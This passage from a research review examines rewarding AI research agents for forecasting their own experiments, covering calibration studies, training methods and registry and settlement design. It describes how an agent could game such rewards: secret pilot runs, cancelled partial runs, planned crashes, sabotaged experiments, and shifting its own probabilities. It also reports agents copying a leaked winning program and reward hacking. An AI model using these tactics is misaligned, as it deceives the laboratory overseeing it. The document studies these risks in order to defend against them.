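Liu reran Sol and Terra without the rule for this comparison, so their figures differ slightly from the earlier ones. Opus made a reasonable trade, finding 45% of the real effects when an equally strict regression test would have found about 39%. Sol and Terra became too strict. A regression test with a 1% false-alarm rate would have found about 25% of the real effects, more than Terra and far more than Sol. Liu doesn't claim that the sentence holds the rate of false claims at 5%, since the true rate for Opus could be as high as 8%.

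The rule, a sentence about the standard of proof, changed the agents' probabilities as well as their verdicts. Agents still almost always claimed success if they gave a probability of at least 50%, and almost never otherwise, so the rule pushed many probabilities below 50%. The standard of proof doesn't affect whether a given model will beat the benchmark. Some of the shift may have come from agents submitting different models under the rule, but it seems more likely that they chose a verdict and then a probability to match.

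In a separate experiment, Liu added a sentence about earlier research instead. Terra claimed success in 87% of datasets when told that this research pointed to a genuine signal, and in 34% of the same datasets when told that success was very unlikely. The rates were 61% and 32% for Opus, and 59% and 19% for Sol. Some response is reasonable because a claim about earlier research is evidence, but the agents also had 700 months of data to look at. Two runs of the same commercial agent on the same dataset with the same instructions reached different verdicts 12–20% of the time, which is a reason to average several forecasts before recording one.

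Kaddour and colleagues told the agent that reviewed the finished code to look for bugs instead of asking it whether the code was correct. This lowered the average estimate of the chance of success by 13 to 15 percentage points, but it remained far too high. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on failed attempts than on successful ones, as they should, though the difference could be chance. GPT's fell equally on both. Rescaling GPT's original probabilities to match its record, without a new prompt, cut the average gap between stated probabilities and success rates from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can't help the laboratory decide which attempts are more likely to work.

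### Does predicting help the agent do better research?

Even if agents' forecasts start out poor, rewarding them might be worthwhile if making forecasts improved the research. The most direct evidence is Smith's experiment, which compared versions of his system, each lacking one part, over ten runs of 15 evaluated attempts. By the fifteenth attempt, the version without the prediction step had reached an average best score of 0.843, against 0.794 for the full system. Fifteen independent attempts would be expected to produce a best score of about 0.846, at roughly a seventh of the full system's computing cost.

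The agent did better without the prediction step, though with ten runs per version only differences of at least 0.063 would be reliably detectable. The version without predictions also lacked the agent's notes on what was blocking its progress, so the effect of predictions alone is unknown. Smith, an independent researcher working alone, tested only one model, GLM-4.7, on one problem. But he registered the design in advance and expected the opposite result, which makes it less likely that wishful thinking biased his analysis.

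Smith goes further and argues that rewarding the predictions wouldn't fix them. He says it would give the agent a second target to optimise, with no guarantee that hitting it would lead to better algorithms. One of his runs shows how this can happen with an ordinary target. The score that the agent was optimising reached the highest level in the study, while the same algorithm's score on a held-out test fell from 0.844 to 0.699. But Smith never trained anything on prediction accuracy. His agent predicted because its instructions told it to and gained nothing by being right, so the experiment is weak evidence about an agent rewarded for accuracy.

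### Why the studies seem to disagree

Smith's agents overestimated results, while Bansal and colleagues' models seemed to underestimate them. Part of this conflict disappears once the slope is read the other way, as a sign that the models exaggerate in both directions, because such models will also overrate the ideas they like. The rest probably comes from differences in what the forecasters had to judge.

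Bansal and colleagues' models judged a list of changes, half of them meant to do harm, and the prompt reminded them that changes sometimes make the score worse. The programs they started from also had plenty of room to get better or worse. The models had no reason to expect improvement, and on average their predictions were neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic. Smith's agent predicted the result of its own next attempt, which it had just devised as an improvement. It was usually trying to beat the best version so far, which gets harder as the search goes on. In the search that produced Smith's main algorithm, only 17 of about 64 evaluated attempts beat the previous best.

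Suppose an agent thinks of ten changes and tries the one with the highest predicted gain. That idea ranked first partly because the agent overrated it, so its actual gain will fall short of the prediction on average, even if the ten predictions were right on average. With Opus's slope of 0.80, a top-ranked idea with a predicted gain of 1.5σ would gain about 1.2σ.

Models' bias toward their own ideas seems to matter less than the bias from selecting which experiments to run. Bansal and colleagues compared each model's predictions for its own ideas with other models' predictions for the same ideas, and the average difference was 0.01σ (95% interval −0.06σ to 0.08σ). Kaddour and colleagues got mixed results on only 25 tasks. GPT rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. A laboratory should therefore expect a forecast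 to be too optimistic because the agent chose the experiment, regardless of which model proposed it. Having another model make the forecast won't remove this bias unless that model also sees the ideas the agent rejected, or the laboratory corrects for the selection.

### What a reward could use now

Agents most reliably predict whether a change will raise or lower the score, or how several changes will rank. A laboratory could ask the agent only for the direction and set the probability from the agent's record on similar tasks. If Opus's predictions are right 82% of the time, the laboratory would record 82% for whichever direction Opus names. The average Brier reward would then be about 0.85, against roughly 0.75 for a forecaster that knows only how often changes help. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study supplied their own probabilities and earned 0.10 to 0.60 less than they would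 have by forecasting the corresponding base rate.

Rewarding the agent only for predicting the right direction still gives it a stake in the result and doesn't distinguish confident predictions from marginal ones. Rewarding it for ranking a batch of ideas correctly requires the laboratory to run some of the ideas the agent ranked low, to check the ranking. Kanke ran them all, which is practical when experiments are cheap. When they are expensive, the laboratory could run a few at random, as researchers did in the replication market used to choose which studies to replicate. Records of earlier experiments should also help. Bansal and colleagues report that *Language Models as AI Research World Models* found that such records improve predictions of how much a change to a language-model training recipe will gain.

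The probabilities aren't yet reliable enough for a laboratory to safely skip an experiment because the agent gave it a 95% chance of failure, or publish a result because the agent was 95% sure of it. The check for sabotage described earlier is also shaky, since it needs an independent forecaster whose probability drops when it reads a bad program. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study gave finished code an average 61–77% chance of working when only 22–35% of it worked, even though nobody was trying to deceive them.

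## Does training on prediction scores produce better forecasters and better researchers?

Language models trained on prediction scores get better at forecasting news events and predicting which research ideas will work. There is much less evidence that they get better at acting on what they know. In the most careful test so far, random rewards produced most of the improvement that had seemed to come from learning to predict. Nobody appears to have trained a research agent on scored forecasts of its own experiments.

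### From a score to a training signal

The usual training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A language model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that its answers differ, and each answer receives a reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards for the group more likely and the others less likely. Each forecast is compared only with other forecasts of the same event, so the difficulty of the question largely cancels out. If the agent also chose the experiment in each attempt, difficulty would not cancel out, and attempts with easily predicted experiments would get higher rewards than attempts with hard ones.

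*FutureWorld* applies this to a daily stream of questions. At eight each evening, the agent receives 500 questions whose answers should be known the next day. It attempts each one four times, and each attempt must include at least one web search and end with a probability. The system stores the attempts, and the following evening it looks up the outcomes, calculates the negative squared errors and updates the model. The update covers the agent's search queries as well as its final number, so the agent can also learn what to look for. On average, 36% of the questions had no available answer by then, and the system discarded them.

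Suppose the agent says 60%, 65%, 75% and 80% in its four attempts at one question, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.16, −0.12, −0.06 and −0.04, so training favours the 80% forecast most. If the event doesn't happen, training favours the 60% forecast most. One question teaches the agent little. But if the agent meets many such questions and 70% of the events happen, these opposite effects nearly cancel. On average, the 65% and 75% forecasts score 0.004 above the group's average per question and the 60% and 80% forecasts score 0.004 below it, so training moves the forecasts towards 70%.

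Standard GRPO breaks this because, after subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which here is 0.05 if the event happens and 0.11 if it doesn't. As with the skill score, a divisor that depends on the outcome makes a proper rule improper. The 80% forecast would now gain 0.44 on average and the 60% forecast would lose 0.57, so training would push the forecasts above 70%.

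The distortion has a simple form when the forecasts lie close together. Let p be their average, s their standard deviation and b the true chance of the event. Before the division, a forecast slightly above the average, by an amount e, has an expected advantage of about 2e(b − p), which is zero when p = b. After the division, it is about

(2b − 1) × e/s.

This is positive whenever b exceeds 50%, however high the forecasts already are, so training pushes them towards 100%. If b is below 50%, training pushes them towards 0%. The Brier reward in effect becomes the naive formula, which gives a reward of 1 minus the distance between forecast and outcome. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and laboratories that train on forecast scores should probably use it.

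The damage is smallest for questions with near-certain answers. *FutureWorld* gives the example of whether the day's highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a particular two-degree range, to which the answer is usually no. The damage would be greater for an agent predicting the result of a change that has a 60% chance of working.

### What happened to the forecasts

*FutureWorld* trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days and tested the original models and each day's versions on the same 500 questions. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, generally rose over the eight days. The Brier loss fell, and so did the expected calibration error, which sorts forecasts into ten equal bands and averages the gap in each band between the forecasts and how often the events happened. The trained models also improved on multiple-choice and numerical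 questions, which were not in their training. On some days they beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

*FutureWorld* describes two earlier projects that also trained models on the Brier score. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues (2025) used more than 110,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket and a 14-billion-parameter model. Scott Jeen and colleagues (2026) used about 10,000 questions and a 120-billion-parameter model. Both projects reported better forecasts. They gathered the information for each question before training, so the models learned to weigh evidence but not to find it.

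Training for calibration alone could make a model less accurate by pushing its predictions toward base rates. That did not happen in *FutureWorld*, which used a Brier reward that also rewards telling apart events that happen from those that don't.

It is harder to tell how much the models learned about the world. The agents could read prediction markets during their searches, so some of the improvement may come from learning to look up the odds, which a research agent couldn't do for its own experiments. Some may also come from learning to follow the answer format, because small models often break format rules and an answer without a valid probability earned the worst possible reward. A comparison group trained on rewards unrelated to the outcomes would have settled this.

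### Learning from other people's experiments

A research agent can't finish 500 of its own experiments a day, but other people have already published many results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers. Each example gives the research goal and summaries of two ideas, with all results removed, and the model must predict which idea did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with the right answers, then tested it on 1,585 others. In each test pair, at least one idea was newer than anything in the model's original training data.

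Fine-tuning on labelled answers is already training on a prediction score. It minimises −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and this is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. The models can't influence the outcomes, because the experiments are over. However, both studies in this part measure whether the model picked the winner, not whether its probabilities were calibrated.

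Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) tried the same with a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They built 11,488 pairs from the leaderboards of PapersWithCode, a website that tracked benchmark results in machine learning, and held back 869 for testing. Most pairs concern language processing.

Both groups showed the model every pair twice, in opposite orders, and counted it as right only if it chose the winner both times. A model that guesses at random each time scores 25%. One that consistently prefers something irrelevant, such as longer descriptions, scores about 50%.

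| Test | Trained model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | 77.0% (GPT-4.1) | 51.4% (same model, untrained) |
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs on language processing | 64.4% (GPT-4.1) | 48.9% (majority of five experts) |
| Mule and colleagues, 869 pairs on language processing | 77.1% (Qwen3-8B) | 61.1% (GPT-5, untrained) |
| Mule and colleagues, 705 pairs from other fields | 45.7% (Qwen3-8B) | 46.0% (GPT-5, untrained) |

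Wen and colleagues compared the model with 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The model was right on 29 of the 45 pairs and the researchers' majority vote on 22, but this difference could be luck. Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact gives 27 correct. The experts did not face the rule about opposite orders, though, so the model may be further ahead than these figures suggest. On 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, whose results no model could have read, the model was right 21 times, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 47% to 78%.

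The last row of the table matters most for a laboratory. Its pairs come from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, and they are harder because they include near-ties, which the researchers had excluded from the main test. Still, the trained model lost its whole advantage over GPT-5, probably because it had learned what tends to work in language processing and little about research in general. Some skill did transfer within AI research. Another version of the small model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, scored 67% on pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, though their own fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 77% on a similar set.

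Both groups also checked for shortcuts. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose features that might give away the winner, such as being more specialised, and kept 289 that were neither very common nor very rare among the winners. Their predictor's accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 69% when it didn't. The predictor therefore uses such cues but does not depend on them. Mule and colleagues found that most of their models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, which may be reasonable because newer ideas are often better.

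Teaching the models to explain their predictions went worse. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to the right answer, its accuracy fell to 48%. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward of 3 for the right winner and −3 for the wrong one, plus a small reward for laying out the answer correctly. One model stopped reasoning and still earned the layout reward. When the researchers penalised short answers, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each prediction. A model trained with Dr. GRPO began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent" when neither description had a date. The models trained with reinforcement learning still predicted well, with about 71–73% accuracy. Rewarding correct predictions evidently does little to improve the explanations, so a laboratory should not expect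 better forecasts to come with better reasons.

### Using predictions to choose and propose experiments

Forecasts are useful to a laboratory if they lead it to better experiments. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* describes a test of this on the training recipe of a small language model. A world model here is one that predicts an experiment's result before anyone runs it. In each of eight rounds, sixteen new candidate changes arrived, and the forecaster, Claude Opus 5 with no special training, chose three to run from those still available. When its prompt included 244 results from earlier experiments on the same small model, the best improvement it found was 15.8% larger than when it started without any. With 244 results from four other models, it was 11.6% larger.

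These figures are averages over five searches on a single model, and the candidates came from elsewhere, so the test measures how well the forecaster selects changes, not how well it invents them. It shows that better predictions can lead to better choices. Giving the forecaster the earlier results also improved its predictions more than raising its reasoning effort did. The rank correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.89 with those results at the lowest reasoning setting, but at most 0.65 without them, even at the highest setting. For one of five recipes, however, results from the other four did not help the forecaster select better changes.

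In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used predicted gains as a training reward. Their agent, built on the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to training recipes. Rewarding it for measured gains would have cost over $16 million, since testing 25,600 proposals at about 45 GPU-hours each takes more than a million GPU-hours. The researchers instead gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol a list of real results and had it predict each proposal's gain. The agent's reward was this predicted gain, adjusted for novelty and variety.

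Unlike rewarding advance forecasts, this scheme rewards the agent more for a proposal that the forecaster predicts will work, whether or not the prediction is accurate. The agent therefore has an incentive to find changes that the forecaster overrates. With a fixed list of 100 real results, the forecaster at first picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but by the end of training it did so only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance. In one case, it predicted large gains from a change of optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model during training) that actually did harm. Such changes grew from 30% to 79% of the agent's proposals for that family of models.

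The repair was to run the proposals the forecaster currently rated highest and add the results to its list. After four rounds, the forecaster's ranking was still right 61% of the time. The improved system used 200 real runs in its main test. On models that write text from left to right, its proposals reduced the loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by an average of 0.017 bits per byte. The untrained agent's proposals increased the loss by 0.008, and those of GPT-6 Sol with 300 real results in its prompt reduced it by 0.006. However, the trained agent beat GPT-6 Sol in only 52% of direct comparisons, so its advantage came from a few large wins.

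A forecaster trained only on published results would face the same difficulty. As an agent improves, it proposes experiments unlike those in the training data, and the forecaster needs some of their results to stay accurate. Checking random proposals produced an average gain of 0.011, compared with 0.017 for checking the highest-rated ones.

### Does learning to predict help an agent act?

In all of this work, a model's forecasts benefit something other than the model itself. The larger hope for a research agent is that learning to predict the results of its actions will make it act better. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using ALFWorld, a text game where an agent does household chores such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin.

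They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 moments from the game. At each one, the model read the history and the latest action and predicted what it would observe next. It earned a reward of 1 if its prediction was close enough in meaning to the target and 0 otherwise. It never chose an action during training. They then had the model play the game, giving it a list of the allowed actions at each step.

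Earlier work had compared models before and after training on prediction scores and credited the improvement to better predictions. Che and colleagues added two control groups. In one, the target was a real observation from a different moment, so the model practised the same task but learned the wrong facts. In the other, a coin toss decided the reward.

| Training | Success in one attempt | Success at least once in 64 attempts | Failed actions | Correct predictions |
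|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 63.3% | 45.8% |
| True next observation | 37.3% | 83.9% | 19.4% | 57.0% |
| Mismatched observation | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.3% | 27.3% |
| Random reward | 30.4% | 87.2% | 19.5% | 52.8% |

The controls weaken the evidence in the first two rows that prediction training builds skill. Random rewards produced 18.9 of the 25.8 percentage points of improvement. Training on mismatched observations produced 23.1, although it made the model's predictions much worse. The remaining gap of 2.7 points between true and mismatched targets is about as large as the variation between training runs, which the researchers who introduced the method reported as 2.1 points over three runs. The gap of 6.9 points between true targets and random rewards is more likely to be real.

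A reward unrelated to the answer pushes the model in no particular direction on average, so the improvement must come from something else in the training procedure. The untrained model wasted nearly two thirds of its steps on commands the game could not carry out, and every kind of training cut this to below 20% (fourth column). Che and colleagues also found that trained models compared more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often. The control groups therefore seem to have gained mostly from general changes in how the model reasons and writes its commands, where a weak model has much room to improve.

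Another control shows the reward did carry some information. The researchers scored each group of predictions as usual, then shuffled the scores within the group. Success with true targets fell from 37.3% to 28.4%, and with mismatched targets from 34.6% to 31.7%. Giving each prediction its own score therefore helped, even when the target was wrong. Perhaps the model learned the style of the game's descriptions from either kind of target.

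Training on true targets gave the lowest success rate when the model had to write its actions without a list to choose from, at 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% after mismatched targets and 14.3% after random rewards. In ScienceWorld, a text game about school science, training on true observations raised the share of correct predictions from 37% to 72%, but the success rate only rose from 0.7% to 1.7%. Che and colleagues also compared the models' choices at 710 fixed points in the household game. The model trained on true observations had a much stronger preference for the correct next observation than the one trained on mismatched observations. After reasoning, however, the two chose similar actions, so the first model had learned to predict better without using its predictions to decide what to do.

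How far this applies to research agents is uncertain. The household game requires little knowledge that a language model lacks, since even a small model knows that a microwave heats an apple. The main difficulty was probably carrying out the steps, and better predictions help little with that. A research agent built on a current frontier model can already write valid commands, but it may not know which experiments will work. The training also differed from the scheme discussed here, because the model predicted the text of an observation instead of stating a probability, and it practised on actions that another model had taken.

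A study on Rubik's cubes by Gupta and colleagues (2025), which Che and colleagues cite, suggests the opposite. Models that had learned to predict a cube's state represented it more accurately internally, and more accurate representations were associated with larger gains from later training on solving the cube. Solving a cube depends on tracking its state exactly, so a lack of knowledge may have been what limited these models. Whether prediction training helps probably depends on whether an agent is failing because it lacks knowledge.

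### Does prediction training build research judgment?

There is good reason to think research agents fail because they lack this kind of knowledge. Much of research judgment is knowing which experiments are likely to work before running them, and a forecast score trains that directly. It also gives feedback on every experiment. In the running example, where 20 of 100 changes work, a reward for success treats all 80 failures the same, whereas a forecast score distinguishes the failures the agent expected from those it didn't. A laboratory can also score forecasts of old experiments without running new ones.

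The scoring formula lends some support to Smith's objection that a score for accuracy would only give the agent a second target with no tie to good research. In the same example, an agent that can tell promising changes from poor ones earns only 0.04 more per experiment than one that knows just the base rate. Training can therefore mainly teach an overconfident agent that most of its ideas fail, which is useful to know but doesn't help it think of better ones.

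The part of the reward that depends on judgment is also small compared with the variation due to chance. By the same calculation as for human forecasters, a laboratory would need about 93 independent experiments to tell these two agents apart. At Lin and colleagues' estimate of 45 GPU-hours each, those experiments would take about 4,200 GPU-hours, and training needs far more feedback than they would provide. *FutureWorld* probably scored about 2,600 questions in its eight days, using almost no compute to obtain each outcome.

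Lin and colleagues ran into this scarcity. Fine-tuning their agent on 300 past proposals made its new proposals worse, increasing the average loss from 0.008 to 0.012 bits per byte. Fine-tuning on only the proposals that had worked increased it to 0.023. Putting the same 300 results in the untrained agent's prompt instead led to an average gain of 0.004. A few hundred results may be more useful in the prompt than as training data.

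An agent could instead learn to forecast from the published literature, as the models of Wen and colleagues and Mule and colleagues did, and then train on a smaller number of its own experiments. This would provide plenty of data, but published papers leave out most failures, and what the agent learns in one field may not transfer to another. The agent would also have learned to recognise good ideas, which is a different skill from coming up with them. Both groups suggest using their models to reward other models that generate ideas, but neither has tested this. The results of Lin and colleagues make the approach plausible. Forecasting skill wouldn't need to spread to the rest of an agent's work, because the forecaster's predictions would train the idea-generating model directly.

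On the available evidence, prediction training probably helps a laboratory choose between ideas, but it is not yet clear whether it improves the ideas themselves.

### What nobody has tried

No published project appears to reward research agents for accurately forecasting their own experiments. *FutureWorld* rewards agents for accurate forecasts, but of events that they can't influence. The models of Wen and Mule learned from experiments that other people had finished. In Lin and colleagues' system, the forecaster isn't trained and the proposer isn't rewarded for accuracy. Smith's and Kanke's agents did forecast their own experiments, but they weren't rewarded for accuracy either. There is therefore no direct evidence that such rewards make an agent a better researcher, or that they lead it to spoil its experiments.

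A fair test would borrow the controls from the household game. A laboratory could train three copies of one agent, scoring the first copy's forecasts against the true results, the second's against results drawn at random from other experiments, and the third's by coin toss. The second copy could learn how often changes work but not which ones, because its best forecast for every experiment would be the base rate. Afterwards, each copy would propose experiments for a separate system to run, on the same computing budget and with no reward for forecasts. If the copy trained on true results proposed better experiments than the copy trained on random ones, it would have learned something about which ideas work and used it. If the two did equally well, any improvement would have come from the extra training or from learning that most changes fail. The laboratory would have to repeat the training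 several times for each copy, because a difference of two or three points between single runs, as in the household game, could easily be noise.

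## How should forecasts be recorded, settled and paid for?

There is no tested procedure for rewarding a research agent's forecasts of its own experiments, but several groups have built parts of one, mostly to keep agents from overstating their results. In the running example, suppose the laboratory owns the agent's computers, so it can control what happens between the proposal and the reward.

### Freezing the plan

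Before the official run, the agent submits an entry containing a frozen copy of the program, the benchmark, the number of random seeds (25, say), the script that turns the model's answers into a score, the rule for success and the forecast. Fixing these in advance makes it harder for the agent to force the forecast to come true afterwards. Otherwise, it could report whichever benchmark agreed with its forecast, add seeds until the average gain crossed one point, or choose a scoring script that gives a gain of 1.1 instead of 0.9.

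*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* offers a template for such entries. The template covers the exact version of every model, the full text of the prompts, the limits on retries and the rule for excluding malformed answers. A simulation in the same paper suggests that this much detail is necessary. It measured anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate, in language models under 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices, and the effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. An agent free to make those choices after the run could therefore make almost any forecast appear correct.

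The template also allows a plan with several stages, as long as the researcher specifies in advance the rule for moving between them. This suits research agents, whose runs often need repairs. The entry could say that if a run exhausts the computer's memory, the evaluator will halve the batch size and restart the run.

The agent must not be able to edit a forecast after recording it. Smith's agents wrote their predicted range to a file before writing any code, which helps only if nobody can rewrite the file. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which a research agent commits its plans to a version-controlled, append-only record before running the experiments that use them. The agent also lists a cryptographic fingerprint of every file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. The agent keeps these records itself,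 though, and a reviewer built on another company's model checks only afterwards that the plans came before the results.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) concedes that a plan dated only by the project's own repository is weaker evidence than one filed with an outside registry, because whoever controls a repository can usually rewrite its history. The laboratory should therefore send each entry to a service that timestamps it and lets the agent add entries but not change them. The evaluator then starts the official run only after receiving the entry.

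*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a registry of this kind for the whole field. AI scientists would have to register their hypotheses in a structured, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. Registration is extra work for human researchers, but an agent's software can do it in one automatic call, so an agent could skip it only deliberately. Bisht and colleagues admit that getting everyone to agree on one repository would be hard. A single laboratory could set up its own without that agreement, but it would have to add a field for the probability, because the proposal covers hypotheses, not forecasts.

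In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) built a small-scale registry with probabilities for an agent that studies crystal structures. Each hypothesis has an identifier, a probability that the agent states when proposing it, and an append-only log. Only evidence that passes a validation check can change the probability. The software lets the agent mark a hypothesis as supported at 80% or above and as refuted at 20% or below. One hypothesis started at 35% and was marked as refuted at 16%.

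This works as a record, but it would be a bad way to settle a rewarded forecast, because the agent itself sets the probability that has to cross the threshold. An agent rewarded for its first probability could steer its last one to match. Across three research tasks, every hypothesis to which the agent first gave more than 70% ended as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi offer two explanations: either those hypotheses deserved their high probabilities, or the agent didn't test them severely enough. The agent wasn't rewarded for a match, so this isn't evidence of cheating. But a laboratory that settled forecasts this way couldn't tell which explanation was right.

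### Secret pilots

The registry entry shows when the agent made its forecast, but not what the agent already knew. An agent that gives the change a 50% chance of working expects a Brier reward of 0.75. If it first runs the frozen program in secret with the seeds that the evaluator will use, it can forecast 1% or 99%, depending on the result, and earn 0.9999. The registry would show nothing wrong, because the forecast still comes before the official run.

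*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* discusses the same problem in human researchers, who can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. Its template requires them to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to attest that data collection hasn't begun. Dishonest researchers can still lie, but the paper argues that the record makes lying riskier. That argument depends on researchers having a reputation to lose, so it applies to a research agent only if the laboratory penalizes false statements.

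Careful researchers also register things late. Fujimura reported five runs of his system, a pilot and four preregistered runs. He added the pilot to the count in an amendment after seeing three of the later results. Smith launched one arm of his preregistered study without registering it. He also agreed on two amendments in conversation before the work began but wrote them down only three days later. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* reports one hypothesis using a statistic that the researchers chose after seeing a result opposite to the one they expected. We know about these cases because the researchers disclosed them, so we can't infer from them how often people register late without disclosing it.

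An agent may learn the answer without running the experiment. During a temporary data leak in Smith's study, agents in two runs read the study's leaderboard and submitted identical copies of an archived winning program. Smith deleted all 36 runs from that period.

A laboratory need not forbid pilots. Williams's *Preregistration and Incentives* models a researcher who wants to publish and an evaluator who decides whether to let them. If both start with the same information, committing to a design generally doesn't help, because the evaluator would be suspicious of missing results anyway and the researcher would make the same design choices during the study as before it. Commitment can also do harm by limiting what the study can teach. But if the researcher knows more than the evaluator, perhaps from a pilot, preregistration can convey that knowledge credibly. For example, naming the most important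 of several outcomes is more convincing before the results are in. An agent's forecast is similarly useful because it tells the laboratory what the agent knows, and small pilots can add to that knowledge at little expense.

An unlogged full run is different because the agent has already run the experiment the laboratory is about to pay for. The laboratory pays twice for one result, and the agent's high score is not evidence of foresight. If the pilot is logged, the laboratory can also give the pilot's results to the baseline forecaster, so the agent earns only what it adds by interpreting them. If a logged run is a full copy of the experiment, the baseline forecaster will have the result too, and the agent's score relative to the baseline will be close to zero.

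The log must therefore be complete and come from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to computers. Suppose the 25 official runs take four hours each, or 100 hours in total, and the agent declares 20 hours of pilot runs. If the scheduler shows 120 hours of use before the forecast, the 100 undeclared hours are exactly enough for the agent to have secretly run the whole experiment.

The log must include jobs that crashed or that the agent cancelled, because part of a run can reveal most of the result. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasters the first 20% of 682 real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the strongest language models achieved most of their accuracy from the first tenth of the run. An agent could therefore start the full experiment, cancel it after a tenth of the time as if by mistake, and know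 much of the result. Noisy curves and runs with few logged points revealed less.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, keep one log of successful runs and another of everything their agent proposed, including invalid proposals and failures. Fujimura's system also records every call to an outside model and its cost. Neither system's logs would show computing done elsewhere, so the laboratory would also have to restrict the agent's network access.

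The evaluator can make secret runs less useful by choosing the random seeds after the agent forecasts. Suppose the agent's belief about the true gain is a bell curve centred on a gain of one point, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the noise in a single run, and that the old recipe's score is known exactly. If the official test is a single run, a secret run with the same seed would raise the agent's expected reward from 0.75 to nearly 1. A secret run with a different seed would raise it only to 0.79, because the two runs often disagree. If the official test averages 25 runs with new seeds, one secret run would raise the expected reward to 0.83, and a secret copy of all 25 would raise it to 0.94. The agent learns more from a secret copy when the experiment is more reliable, so the evaluator still needs the compute log even with new seeds.

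Forecasts of cheap experiments are the hardest to protect from cheating, because an agent could secretly run the experiment before predicting its result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* quotes the economist John Horton and colleagues, who doubt that preregistration is of much use when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. The laboratory could also run such an experiment itself just as cheaply. Paying for a forecast makes more sense when the experiment is expensive, because the forecast can save money and a secret run is harder to hide.

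### Settling the forecast

The evaluator now launches the frozen program and computes the score with its own script. In Jain and Linares's framework, the agent can change only the values in a marked block of the training program, which excludes the data and the evaluation. The system reads the result from a single line in a fixed format. Smith moved his scoring code out of the agent's reach after an earlier version of his system had stalled. These measures stop the agent from faking a score, but it can still submit a bad program, so the separation of forecaster and experimenter discussed earlier still matters.

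Some runs will produce no usable score. Bansal and colleagues dropped the ideas whose runs had failed, but no reward depended on that choice. If a laboratory cancels a forecast whenever a run crashes, the agent can avoid a loss by making the run crash. With a baseline of 50%, cancelling a 70% forecast would save the agent the 0.24 it loses when the change fails. If the laboratory instead counts a crash as a failure, an agent that forecast failure benefits from a crash.

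It is better to treat a crash as a separate outcome. The agent might forecast a 60% chance of success, 30% of failure and 10% of a crash. Its reward would be 1 minus half the sum of the three squared errors, which reduces to the Brier reward when there are only two outcomes. The agent would earn 0.87 for a success, 0.57 for a failure and 0.37 for a crash. Under this rule alone, the agent could earn 1 by forecasting a 100% chance of a crash and then causing one, so the laboratory should deduct 1 whenever a run crashes. The deduction is the same for every forecast, so it doesn't affect the incentive to report honestly, and it cuts the reward for a planned crash to 0.

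The deduction will sometimes punish an honest agent for bad luck. Zhao and colleagues found that no forecaster, whether a language model or a conventional method, could reliably predict which runs would fail, even after seeing their first 20%. The deduction also makes agents avoid experiments that are likely to crash, which may include some good ones. A smaller deduction would reduce both problems but make planned crashes more rewarding. The evaluator could remove many of the accidental crashes by allowing one restart, under a rule written in the entry.

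Other ambiguous cases need a written rule too. For example, the entry might say that at least 20 completed runs out of 25 are enough, in case some crash. If a forecast depends on a condition that isn't met, the evaluator should cancel it and give the agent the same reward whatever it forecast. *Hearsay* (2026) includes such a record, with 59 predictions registered for its later experiments and every miss listed. Of these predictions, 45 held as written and 12 did not. The paper did not evaluate the other two because they depended on an earlier prediction that had missed. The record has no probabilities, so it can't show whether the researchers were overconfident.

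After settlement, someone independent of the agent should re-run a random sample of the experiments. Jain and Linares first measure how much the score varies between seeds, then re-run the agent's best result on new seeds and credit it only if the gain exceeds that variation by a fixed margin. This guards well against lucky successes, but a forecast reward mainly encourages unnecessary failures, so the sample must include failures too.

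If an agent made its experiment fail on purpose, re-running the same program would only repeat the failure. Fujimura's reviewer re-runs each study from its records, which can catch a misreported number but not a badly designed experiment. For some of the sample, a different model should therefore write new code from the description of the change. In Bansal and colleagues' test, two models that implemented the same ideas usually got nearly the same score, so a large difference would be a good reason to read the original program.

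### How seed noise limits the score

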